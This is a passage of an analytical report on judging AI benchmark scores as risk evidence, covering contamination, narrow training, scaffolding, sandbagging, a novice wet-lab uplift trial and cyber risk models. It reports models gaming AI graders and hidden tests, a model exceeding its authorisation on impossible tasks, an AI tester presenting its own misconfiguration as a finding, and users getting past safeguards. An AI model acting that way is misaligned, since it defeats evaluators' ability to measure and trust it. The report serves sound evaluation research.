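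The size of a gain can also be a clue. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from pushing a measure depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. If such gaps are common enough, pushing the measure further can harm the goal. Similarly, when huge errors in a test score are possible, as they are with leaked answers, an astonishing score is more likely to contain one. A sudden leap on one test therefore deserves more suspicion than a steady rise.

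### The case for keeping the estimate

There is a good argument for keeping the 1.5% estimate. The experts may have known that developers compete on benchmarks, and a careful expert would have allowed for narrow training when answering, as the forecaster in the first example did by giving it a 10% probability. A reader who lowers the estimate to 1% because the model might have had narrow training has counted that possibility twice. A change is justified only by evidence about how the model reached the score.

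Discounting after the fact also encourages motivated reasoning. Any real model will differ in dozens of ways from the one the experts imagined, so a company that wants to release it can always find a difference that makes the risk look smaller, and campaigners can find one that makes it look larger. Shafer points out that, outside planned experiments, Bayesians themselves decide which evidence to treat as new, which makes this kind of selection easy.

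Before finding out the route, the forecaster in the first example should expect a 90% chance that the estimate will rise slightly, from 1.5% to 1.6%, and a 10% chance that it will fall sharply, to 0.6%. These changes average out to zero, so nobody can consistently expect an investigation of the route to lower their estimate. If an organisation investigates one model after another and nearly always ends up with a lower risk, either its original estimates were too high or its investigations are biased.

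The argument for keeping the estimate assumes that the experts were good at imagining the result, and people often aren't. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked Princeton undergraduates how likely Bill Clinton was to have won or lost a particular swing state in 1992. Students who had just seen Clinton's result in another state gave an average of 64% for the same result in the second. Those who only supposed the first result gave 53%, about the same as the 51% from students who had no first state to consider. The students who had seen a real result were also more accurate. In two experiments with cards, the average answers hardly differed, but the students who only supposed a result were again less accurate.

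If biologists are like these students, the 1.5% may understate how worried they would be once a model had actually matched the virologists. That similarity is very uncertain, since the students made quick guesses and the experts had set aside hours for the survey. Still, the possibility is a reason not to assume that the 1.5% should only be corrected downwards.

Some experts may not have considered narrow training, in which case their 1.5% estimate covers only general improvement. Adding a 10% chance of narrow training, at a risk of 0.6%, would lower the estimate only to about 1.4%. The omission matters much more if there is evidence that a particular model reached its score through narrow training.

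## Find out how the model reached the score

In the last section, a forecaster cut their estimate from 1.5% to 0.6% after learning that a model had reached the score through narrow training. Announcements of scores rarely explain how the model reached them, so someone usually has to work it out from the model's behaviour. Different ways of reaching a score leave different signs, and several may contribute to the same score.

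| Route | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model can write out test questions that nobody gave it | New questions of the same kind and difficulty |
| Narrow training | One score is high and scores on similar tests are ordinary | Familiar questions with altered details |
| Extra computing at test time | Each answer takes a long time and costs a lot | The same test at several effort settings |
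| Added tools | The score depends on the software around the model | The same model with and without the tools |
| Cheating | The model gets marks without doing the work | Reading the transcripts |
| General improvement | Scores rise together on many tests | Related benchmarks and private questions |

### Contamination

Benchmark questions spread across the web, where developers collect text to train models, so a model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. The risk grows as a benchmark ages. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a translation benchmark, notes that testers can sometimes detect this contamination but can never undo it.

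The most direct evidence that a model saw a test in training is that it recites the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four base models, which have had the first and largest stage of training but not the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model tends to continue with more questions in the same format. The researchers compared these with the rest of the test and counted a match only if the model had reproduced the whole question, its options and the official answer.

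Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced from memory 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, along with the official solutions and a typo in one problem. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 35% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9% of HumanEval, under 1% of GSM8K and none of GPQA.

The researchers then recalculated the scores, marking every recited question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, dropping it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points.

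This correction is harsh, because a model might have been able to solve a question without having memorised it. ERNIE's HumanEval score dropped from 100% to 3.7% because it had recited all but 3.7% of the problems, and it solved all of the ones it hadn't recited. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that ERNIE got about 92% of the recited questions right and about 86% of the others. If the others were new to it, memory added only about five points to its score of 91%. But they may also have been in the training data even though ERNIE didn't recite them, in which case the comparison is little evidence of what it can do without memorised answers.

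Testing the model on new questions would help show how it reached the score. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a new set of problems modelled on GSM8K. Several model families did worse on the new problems, though the leading models of the time scored only slightly lower. The new questions have to be as hard as the old ones, or a lower score may only reflect the extra difficulty.

A quicker test hides part of a question and asks the model to fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) tried this on six frontier models with 513 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and found signs of memorisation on 72.5% of the questions. The paper also searched for matching text, which identified only 13.8% as contaminated. It estimated that this contamination raised accuracy by three to five percentage points, depending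 on the subject area.

The two methods give such different rates partly because a model can sometimes guess a missing word from the rest of the question. Newly written questions show how often that happens. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested three frontier models, which filled the gaps correctly far less often in new questions than in existing benchmarks. They still filled some correctly, and the researchers suspect that patterns in the questions helped. A high rate of correct guesses is therefore stronger evidence of memorisation when it can be compared with the rate on new questions.

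OpenAI has stopped using one of the tests in its safety framework, partly because of contamination. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a set of real software problems and linked the ability to solve such problems unaided to the "Medium" level of risk from autonomous models. The company dropped the test eighteen months later. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the test as "increasingly contaminated" and adds that many of the tasks were faulty.

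The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked the tasks that models often failed. These made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and at least 59.4% of them (16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. A good programmer could easily fail these tasks, but a model that remembered the accepted solution could pass. A score far above 84% on this benchmark would therefore be a reason to suspect memorisation.

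OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It has 1,865 tasks, and according to the software company Tessl they come from public, held-out and commercial code, which makes leaks less likely. But OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks were also broken. Keeping questions private protects against contamination, but fewer people can then find mistakes in them. The questions may not stay private either, since testing a company's model usually means sending them to its servers.

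### Narrow training

A developer can raise a model's score without seeing the test questions. It can train the model on thousands of newly written, similar problems, on the answer format, or on whatever the marking scheme favours.

A recital test won't detect this, because the model has nothing to recite. New questions of the same type may not detect it either, because the model has practised that type. Testers have to change the questions enough that a practised response goes wrong. MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo released in 2026, does this for 89 coding tasks by changing the requirements or the starting code. A change can be as small as requiring file names in lower case.

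*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper interprets these drops as a sign that the models may be overfitted to the original tasks.

That is plausible, but the altered tasks may also be harder for everybody, which would explain why the two models lost similar amounts. Giving both versions to human programmers would help separate the explanations, as would including a model that its developer is known not to have tuned. Even with the changes, Kimi still solved two-thirds of the tasks and kept 5.5 points of its 8-point lead over DeepSeek's model.

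The same method would work for the VCT. A virologist could change one detail of an experiment so that a different fault becomes the right diagnosis. A model that understands the problem should change its answer, while one that has learned to match typical questions with typical answers will often repeat its old answer.

### Extra computing and added tools

Many models have effort settings that let them work on a question for longer before they answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads an index of nine tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. According to O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, the model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach that score, and generated almost four times as much text as the median model. It scores 62 at a lower setting, level with its rivals, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s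 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, so the extra computing accounts for its whole lead.

Spending more on computing is a fair way to reach the score, since anyone who pays for it gets the better answers. The expense mainly affects who can afford them. At $26.54 each, a hundred answers would cost about $2,650, which wouldn't stop a determined attacker. Computing cost is therefore a poor reason to lower a risk estimate by much, unless it is many times this amount. Testers can detect when a model reached the score this way by running the test at several settings and publishing the cost next to each score.

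Added tools can make a bigger difference. Developers often give a model extra software, called scaffolding, that lets it run programs, look things up and try again after a mistake. CodeSOTA's *Is SWE-bench Verified Contaminated?* reports that one model scored 69% on SWE-bench Verified without scaffolding and 81% with it. That 12-point difference is twice the improvement in the best score over the six months that OpenAI examined.

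Tools also make it hard to compare older and newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. MindStudio, which sells AI software, points out that OpenAI used an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and that the older models in the same chart were tested under less favourable conditions. Some of the apparent jump may come from the adapter.

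The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also reports a gain that mixes the effects of a newer model and stronger scaffolding. The score is the share of freelance projects on which human judges rate an AI agent's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the Center released the test, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8% with stronger scaffolding. A tester would have to run the older models with the new scaffolding to separate the two effects.

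The risk also depends on whether the tools are public and work with downloadable models. The second forecaster in the last section more than doubled the estimate for that case. If only the developer has the tools, few people can use the ability.

### Cheating on the test

Models sometimes get points without doing the task. A model with access to a computer may find the answer file or alter the program that checks its work. A model may also write whatever the grader tends to like, which is a particular problem when the grader is another AI. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", even when that differs from what the user wanted.

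None of this shows in the score, so someone has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did during the test. They can also reveal contamination. Terminal-Bench gives models computer tasks and checks the results with hidden tests. Schaeffer and Räuker reported in 2026 that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden tests in 23% of its attempts, though its instructions didn't contain them. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When a task was edited to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 kept following the rule.

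*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the check with Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which stated apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. The paper then asked each model to list the instructions it had received, and wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it. This time, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 on 6 of 66.

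Some of these cases may be innocent. In one task, the model had to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, and it listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Harmony textbooks give standard ranges, so it could have known them without seeing the test. The count of cases also came from another AI. But general knowledge doesn't easily explain why K3.1 would obey a rule that its instructions contradict, and the contrast with Kimi K3 also suggests that general knowledge isn't the full explanation.

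Testers can also set impossible tasks. OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when tested without the safeguards it has in normal use, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A benchmark maker could mix a few unsolvable questions into a test, because any marks a model gets on them can't come from solving the problem.

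### General improvement and the Epoch AI comparison

If a model has improved in general, its scores on related tests should rise too. This is easy to check with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and o3 scored 147.1 the following April, a rate of about 13 points a year.

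o3, the model that met the condition in the biological risk survey, was about as good overall as the trend would predict. Another company's model had also beaten the median virologist on the VCT 14 months earlier. Both facts suggest that o3's result came mostly from general improvement, but they don't prove it, because a model can be ordinary overall and still have had extra training in virology. o3's scores on other biology tests would be better evidence.

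Uneven scores don't prove narrow training either, since gaps of a few points between subjects are evidently normal. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* divides the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, 164 in software engineering and 166 overall. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering and 164 overall.

Epoch AI has also compared models on work that no public benchmark contains. It uses tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marks the results against the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6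 Astra, both averaged 65%.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models on Epoch AI's tasks, and none met the employee standard either. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index.

One explanation, from Hong and colleagues in October, is that developers sometimes train models to the benchmark. Another is that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, while much office work is open-ended. The models in the October round did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgment. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, which would make it worse at open-ended work.

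Results on another new benchmark are evidence against the first explanation, narrow training, at least for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 tasks that its team made with 14 specialist partners in fields including biology, law and chip design. The benchmark had come out only that month, so neither company had had long to train for it. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. If narrow training were the main reason for its index score, it should have done worse on these tasks too. Its shortfall on Epoch AI's tasks therefore looks more like a weakness at open-ended work than a sign of tuning. But a model can lead a general index and fall short on a particular kind of work, which is a problem for any risk estimate that mentions only the score.

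### When the score is too low

A model can also score below its real ability if the tester writes poor instructions, allows too little computing power or leaves out a useful tool. Hong and colleagues describe a case in which the tester was an AI, GPT-6 Astra. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

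Human testers also run into limits. *How Good Are GLM5.2, Claude Fable 5, and Others* reports results from giving Claude Fable 5 each of 250 coding tasks five times at the default effort setting. The testers then lost access to the model before they could try the higher settings, so the result is a minimum for what Fable 5 can do.

Refusals are a particular problem in biology. If a model's safeguards make it decline a virology question, the tester may record a wrong answer, even though someone who gets past the safeguards would still get the model's help. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz lists sandbagging among the worries about GPT-6.2 Astra.

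Testers can reduce these errors by trying several prompts, raising the computing limit, counting refusals separately and testing a version without safeguards. They can also train the model briefly on similar problems. If a few examples raise the score sharply, the model probably had the ability already. The same training would make a high score suspect, but here it helps find the upper limit of what the model can do.

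Because of these errors, a model's failure to reach a bar is weak reassurance unless the testers tried hard to find the dangerous ability. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 40% chance of having such an ability, and the test detects it 70% of the time when it is present and never reports it when it is absent. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability is still 17% (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, divided by 0.12 + 0.6). If the testers try harder and raise the detection rate to 95%, the chance after a failure falls to about 3%.

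The reassurance also weakens over time, because developers and users keep building better tools for models already on sale. The 12-point gain on SWE-bench Verified suggests that a model that falls five points short without scaffolding may pass with it. A company that wants a rule-out (a finding that a model is clearly below a capability threshold) therefore needs a score some distance below the bar, from a test run with good tools and plenty of computing power.

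### What outsiders can learn

A developer can search its own training data for test questions. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on a small language model, looked for documents that shared runs of five words with benchmark questions, giving more weight to rarer runs. In the data for a later training stage, it also looked for paraphrased questions. Outsiders can't do this if a company keeps its data secret, as the leading American developers generally do.

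Outsiders can still run many of the other tests. They can give any publicly available model new or altered questions, and compare its scores at different effort settings or with and without tools. The release date can help too, since a model can't have trained on questions written after its training ended. The recital test is harder to use because it works best on base models, and the leading companies don't release theirs.

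These tests are better at finding contamination than at ruling it out. The recital experiment counted only near-exact matches, so it would have missed a model that had learned from reworded questions. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell narrow training from a genuine effort to make a model better at virology, because both can involve thousands of virology problems. The difference may not matter much for a risk estimate, as long as the model still does well on altered questions.

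Sometimes the benchmark itself is too poorly documented to judge. Mantell and Stewart report on eight benchmarks that Epoch AI had reviewed. Epoch AI verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

A developer that announces a score could answer most of these questions in a page listing the effort setting, the tools, the number of attempts and refusals, and the results of a search for the test questions in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for reports of such searches and scores adjusted for contamination to become standard practice. For a test like the VCT, a developer may have good reason not to publish details. It could instead let an outside group test a version of the model without safeguards on new questions, and publish only the difference between the old and new scores.

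## Check the score against hands-on work

o3 seems to have reached its VCT score mostly through general improvement, so there is little reason to discount the score itself. It could still be a poor guide to the risk. The experts in the 2025 forecast were estimating the chance that people cause a deadly epidemic, whereas the VCT asks for answers to written questions. In the summer of 2025, Active Site gave o3 and its main rivals to beginners in a real laboratory. About as many people finished the work without the models as with them.

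### What a score is evidence of

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a test score, not of the test itself. For example, a high VCT score is good evidence that a model can diagnose a failed experiment from a written description. It is weaker evidence that a virologist would work faster with the model, and weaker still that a beginner could make a virus with it.

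Messick also described two ways a test can mislead. It can reward something other than the ability it is meant to measure (construct-irrelevant variance), as happens when answers leak. It can also leave out part of that ability (construct underrepresentation), which keeping the questions secret does not fix. The VCT is a written test, so it leaves out all the manual work.

*Measuring what Matters* defines construct validity as how well a score supports claims about the ability in question. Of the 445 benchmark articles in the review, 53.4% offered some evidence of it and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Predictive validity, meaning whether the score predicts performance outside the test, matters most for a risk estimate. For the VCT, predictive validity would mean that people get further in the laboratory with a high-scoring model than with a low-scoring one or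 none, which reading the questions can't establish.

Newer tests are designed to be closer to laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks. According to the paper, existing benchmarks may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results because they use charts and images selected for scientific papers. A beginner's results are presumably more ambiguous than most.

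### How a test's meaning changes

A fixed test can undergo construct drift, meaning that it comes to measure something different as models, training and use change. For example, a long division test mostly measures typing rather than arithmetic once pupils have calculators.

With AI benchmarks, drift often takes the form of saturation, when nearly every new model gets the same questions right. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* using item response theory, which estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many tasks are no longer informative, but a harder set still separates the models. Recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk. So a benchmark's overall score can become less useful while some of its questions remain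 informative.

Once models saturate these tests, safety teams also lose their main use for them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, points out that companies could once cite below-expert scores to help rule out a risk. Models now beat the experts on most of these benchmarks. A model that can't answer questions about virology probably can't teach it, but one that answers them well may still not be able to get a beginner through the practical work.

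The risk tied to a given score can also rise over time. If people get better at using models, or developers build laboratory software around them, a model with o3's score could help a beginner more in 2027 than it did in 2025.

### The Active Site trial

Early research on uplift in biology mostly concerned information. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies in which people used models to gather information and write plans for an attack. They knew of no study that connected this planning to later steps, such as making anything in a laboratory.

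*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial that Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All received four hours of training in using language models. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

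Over the eight weeks, each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use as a tool. Together, these tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

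The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Active Site arranged for them to run without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. One model, o3, had met the survey's condition about two months before the trial began, so the trial is close to a direct check on what that result meant for beginners.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The table gives the difference between the groups for each outcome. A ratio above 1 means the group with models did better.

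| Outcome | Difference in success rate | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | +13.6 points | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 points | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | +6.3 points | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Pipetting (preparatory) | +4.2 points | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA (follow-up) | +3.8 points | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

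Every interval includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant. The interval for the main outcome is wide enough to be compatible with models cutting a beginner's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

The researchers had planned for 18.8% of participants to finish with the internet alone and 40.4% to finish with models, many more than did. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

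The trial is still decent evidence against models having a very large effect on finishing the work, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. Nine people finished, four of them with models. If models made no difference, exactly four of the nine would come from the group with models about 25% of the time. If models doubled the odds of finishing, this would happen about 10% of the time. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now give the doubling about a 30% chance. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 14%.

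Partial progress looks better for the models. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models than without them had got that far. Those with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at that task, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. However, that comparison leaves out the people who gave up, and one significant result among several tasks could be due to chance.

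Hong, Kleinman and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that language models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that the effect is positive. They added this analysis because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance. A modest benefit is probably the best reading of the trial as a whole.

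The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. An attacker would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and connect the steps. But an attacker could study at home, work longer hours and ask other people for help, all of which the trial prohibited.

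### The same generation of models at a computer

Beginners gained far more from models when the work stayed on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models again included o3. They raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. (The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The accuracy itself rose about three and a half times.)

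One of the eight benchmarks was the VCT. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. This is construct drift in human test-takers, because the novices' score with models would have suggested years of virology training a few years earlier, but by 2025 it could just reflect access to a chatbot.

On a written test, a novice can do well by copying the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. On a molecular biology test, novices with models averaged 25.3%, but the best model alone scored 49.2%, so many of them would have done better by copying it. In a laboratory, a novice also has to carry out the model's instructions.

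Only ten people, none with a science background, took the study's written tests, and each answered some questions with models and others without. The comparison with experts isn't quite fair, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. These problems could explain a difference of a few points, but hardly a fivefold difference on the VCT.

Models gave no advantage on one benchmark, a long virology design problem, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given every participant the paper the problem was based on, and they think this removed much of the advantage because nobody needed a model to find the right source. If they are right, an attacker with good sources would gain less from a model than one without. The result is less reliable, though, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

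Safeguards did little to hinder the participants with models, 89.6% of whom showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. The experts' estimate of 0.4% in the 2025 forecast assumed more effective safeguards.

### Why good answers didn't become finished work

One explanation for the laboratory result is that beginners couldn't make good use of the models. They may not know which details to mention or recognise a wrong answer. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with models lost some confidence in them, while the people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

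But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so a lack of practice or enthusiasm may not have been the only problem. A later analysis of the trial's records found that the models had often been wrong.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), published in November 2026 by researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND, examines the task of assembling DNA. The task starts with a problem that needs no manual skill, which is to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants with models who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them completed the task, so manual skill seemed to be the obstacle.

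But the laboratory notebooks showed that many participants had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 of the 60 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Of these 29, the only participants who had a chance of succeeding, 12 succeeded. That is 41%, about twice the 21% (12 out of 56) in the original figures.

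If better advice had put all 60 on the right path and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with models would have completed the task. That is 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues also note that the others might have failed later for a different reason. Still, better advice could close a large part of the gap without any improvement in people's hands-on skills.

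The skills a test leaves out (construct underrepresentation) aren't always hands-on. The VCT tests troubleshooting, and o3 was better at that than nearly all the virologists. Choosing pieces of DNA is also computer work, but models of the same generation often got it wrong. Treating the VCT as a measure of help with virology in general would have hidden this weakness.

Experts disagree about how much a lack of practical experience protects the public from misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a safeguard. The trial partly supports them. Over half of the people working without AI learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But fewer than one in five people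 in this group assembled the DNA correctly, and only five people completed all three core tasks.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The median forecast was that 27% of novices would complete the core tasks with models and 12% without. Every group overestimated both figures:

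| Group | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Perhaps people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

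The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate on how many beginners would succeed, but may not have been on how much the models would help. Their median forecasts imply that models make success about a third more likely, while the superforecasters' imply that models double the chance. The trial's pooled estimate, a ratio of 1.42, is closer to the virologists' figure. That estimate is too imprecise to show which group was right, but expertise may make one part of a forecast more accurate and another part less accurate.

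Three months later, when the forecasters answered again knowing the trial's results, most either lowered their forecast of a major outbreak in 2028 or left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

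A fall of a third is fairly small for a result that surprised most of the forecasters. The fall was probably small because they expected other obstacles to remain. In their forecasts for hypothetical future trials, raising the assumed success rate with models tenfold, from 5% to 50%, raised the median risk only about fourfold, from 0.3% to 1.3%.

That 1.3% is close to the 2025 panel's 1.25% for the scenario in which half of non-experts could make influenza virus. The questions differ in several ways, but the two panels gave similar estimates when asked to assume what beginners can do in a laboratory.

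### Whether the trial is out of date

A common reply is that a trial like this is out of date before it ends, so a null result is weak evidence about current models. Four new frontier models did come out while the trial was running, according to METR, where one of the trial's senior authors works. Medicine has the same problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint.

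The new analysis of the transcripts partly supports this reply. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions, which are common among beginners, much better. The researchers expect that a future trial could show more uplift, which seems right.

How much more is uncertain, because late-2026 models still have trouble with laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real experiments and asked what to do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next experiment, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. An expert could supply such a hint, but a beginner usually couldn't. A 2026 report by Google, Google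 DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found a similar limit among trained scientists, who use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

The forecasters expected slow progress too. After seeing the first trial's results, their median prediction was that 7% of novices with models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Those predictions now look low, since the forecasters didn't have the evidence about the models' mistakes. They had also overestimated the first trial's results by a wide margin, and may have overcorrected.

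The trial is too old to offer much reassurance to someone deciding how to release a new model in December 2026, but it is very well suited to judging what o3's score meant in 2025, because it used o3 itself and started within months of the result. It is evidence that a model could match expert virologists on the VCT without giving beginners a large advantage in the laboratory.

The trial's age doesn't make the VCT a better guide. The models in the trial already outscored most virologists, so an even higher score from a newer model isn't evidence that the gap between answering questions and helping with practical work has closed. Showing that requires evidence about what people do with the model. A null result also becomes outdated sooner than a positive one. If a trial found that a model helped beginners a great deal, better models would probably help at least as much, so the finding would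 stay relevant for as long as people could use them.

METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using benchmarks to assess the models released in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, roughly what a good biology benchmark can cost, but it took four people more than a year to set up. The proposal depends on a company being able to strengthen its safeguards if a trial finds more risk than expected. A company can't do this once a model's weights have been downloaded, so a model with downloadable weights would need testing before release.

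Between trials, researchers could run a cheaper check by giving each new model the beginners' questions from the transcripts, with all their omissions and misunderstandings. This would measure only the advice, but it would reflect the help a beginner gets more closely than a test written by virologists does.

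## Check risk models that take benchmark results as inputs

Estimates of cyber risk rely more heavily on benchmarks because researchers can't give criminals an AI model and count the companies they break into, the way Active Site could give beginners a laboratory and count how many finished the work. The research organisation SaferAI has published risk models that turn benchmark results into expected financial losses. Anyone using such a figure needs to know which benchmark result it is based on, how experts turned that result into probabilities, and whether scores on that benchmark can still rise.

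### From a test task to expected harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start with one kind of attacker, target and method, such as criminals who use ransomware against small firms. They calculate the expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the loss from each success. An attack fails if any of its steps fails, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the attacker has completed the step before.

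To account for AI, experts suppose that a benchmark task is the hardest one a certain AI can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. They then estimate the probability of each step for an attacker with full use of that AI. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a scale for converting test results into probabilities, and each point on the scale is a conditional risk estimate.

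The numbers in this example are invented:

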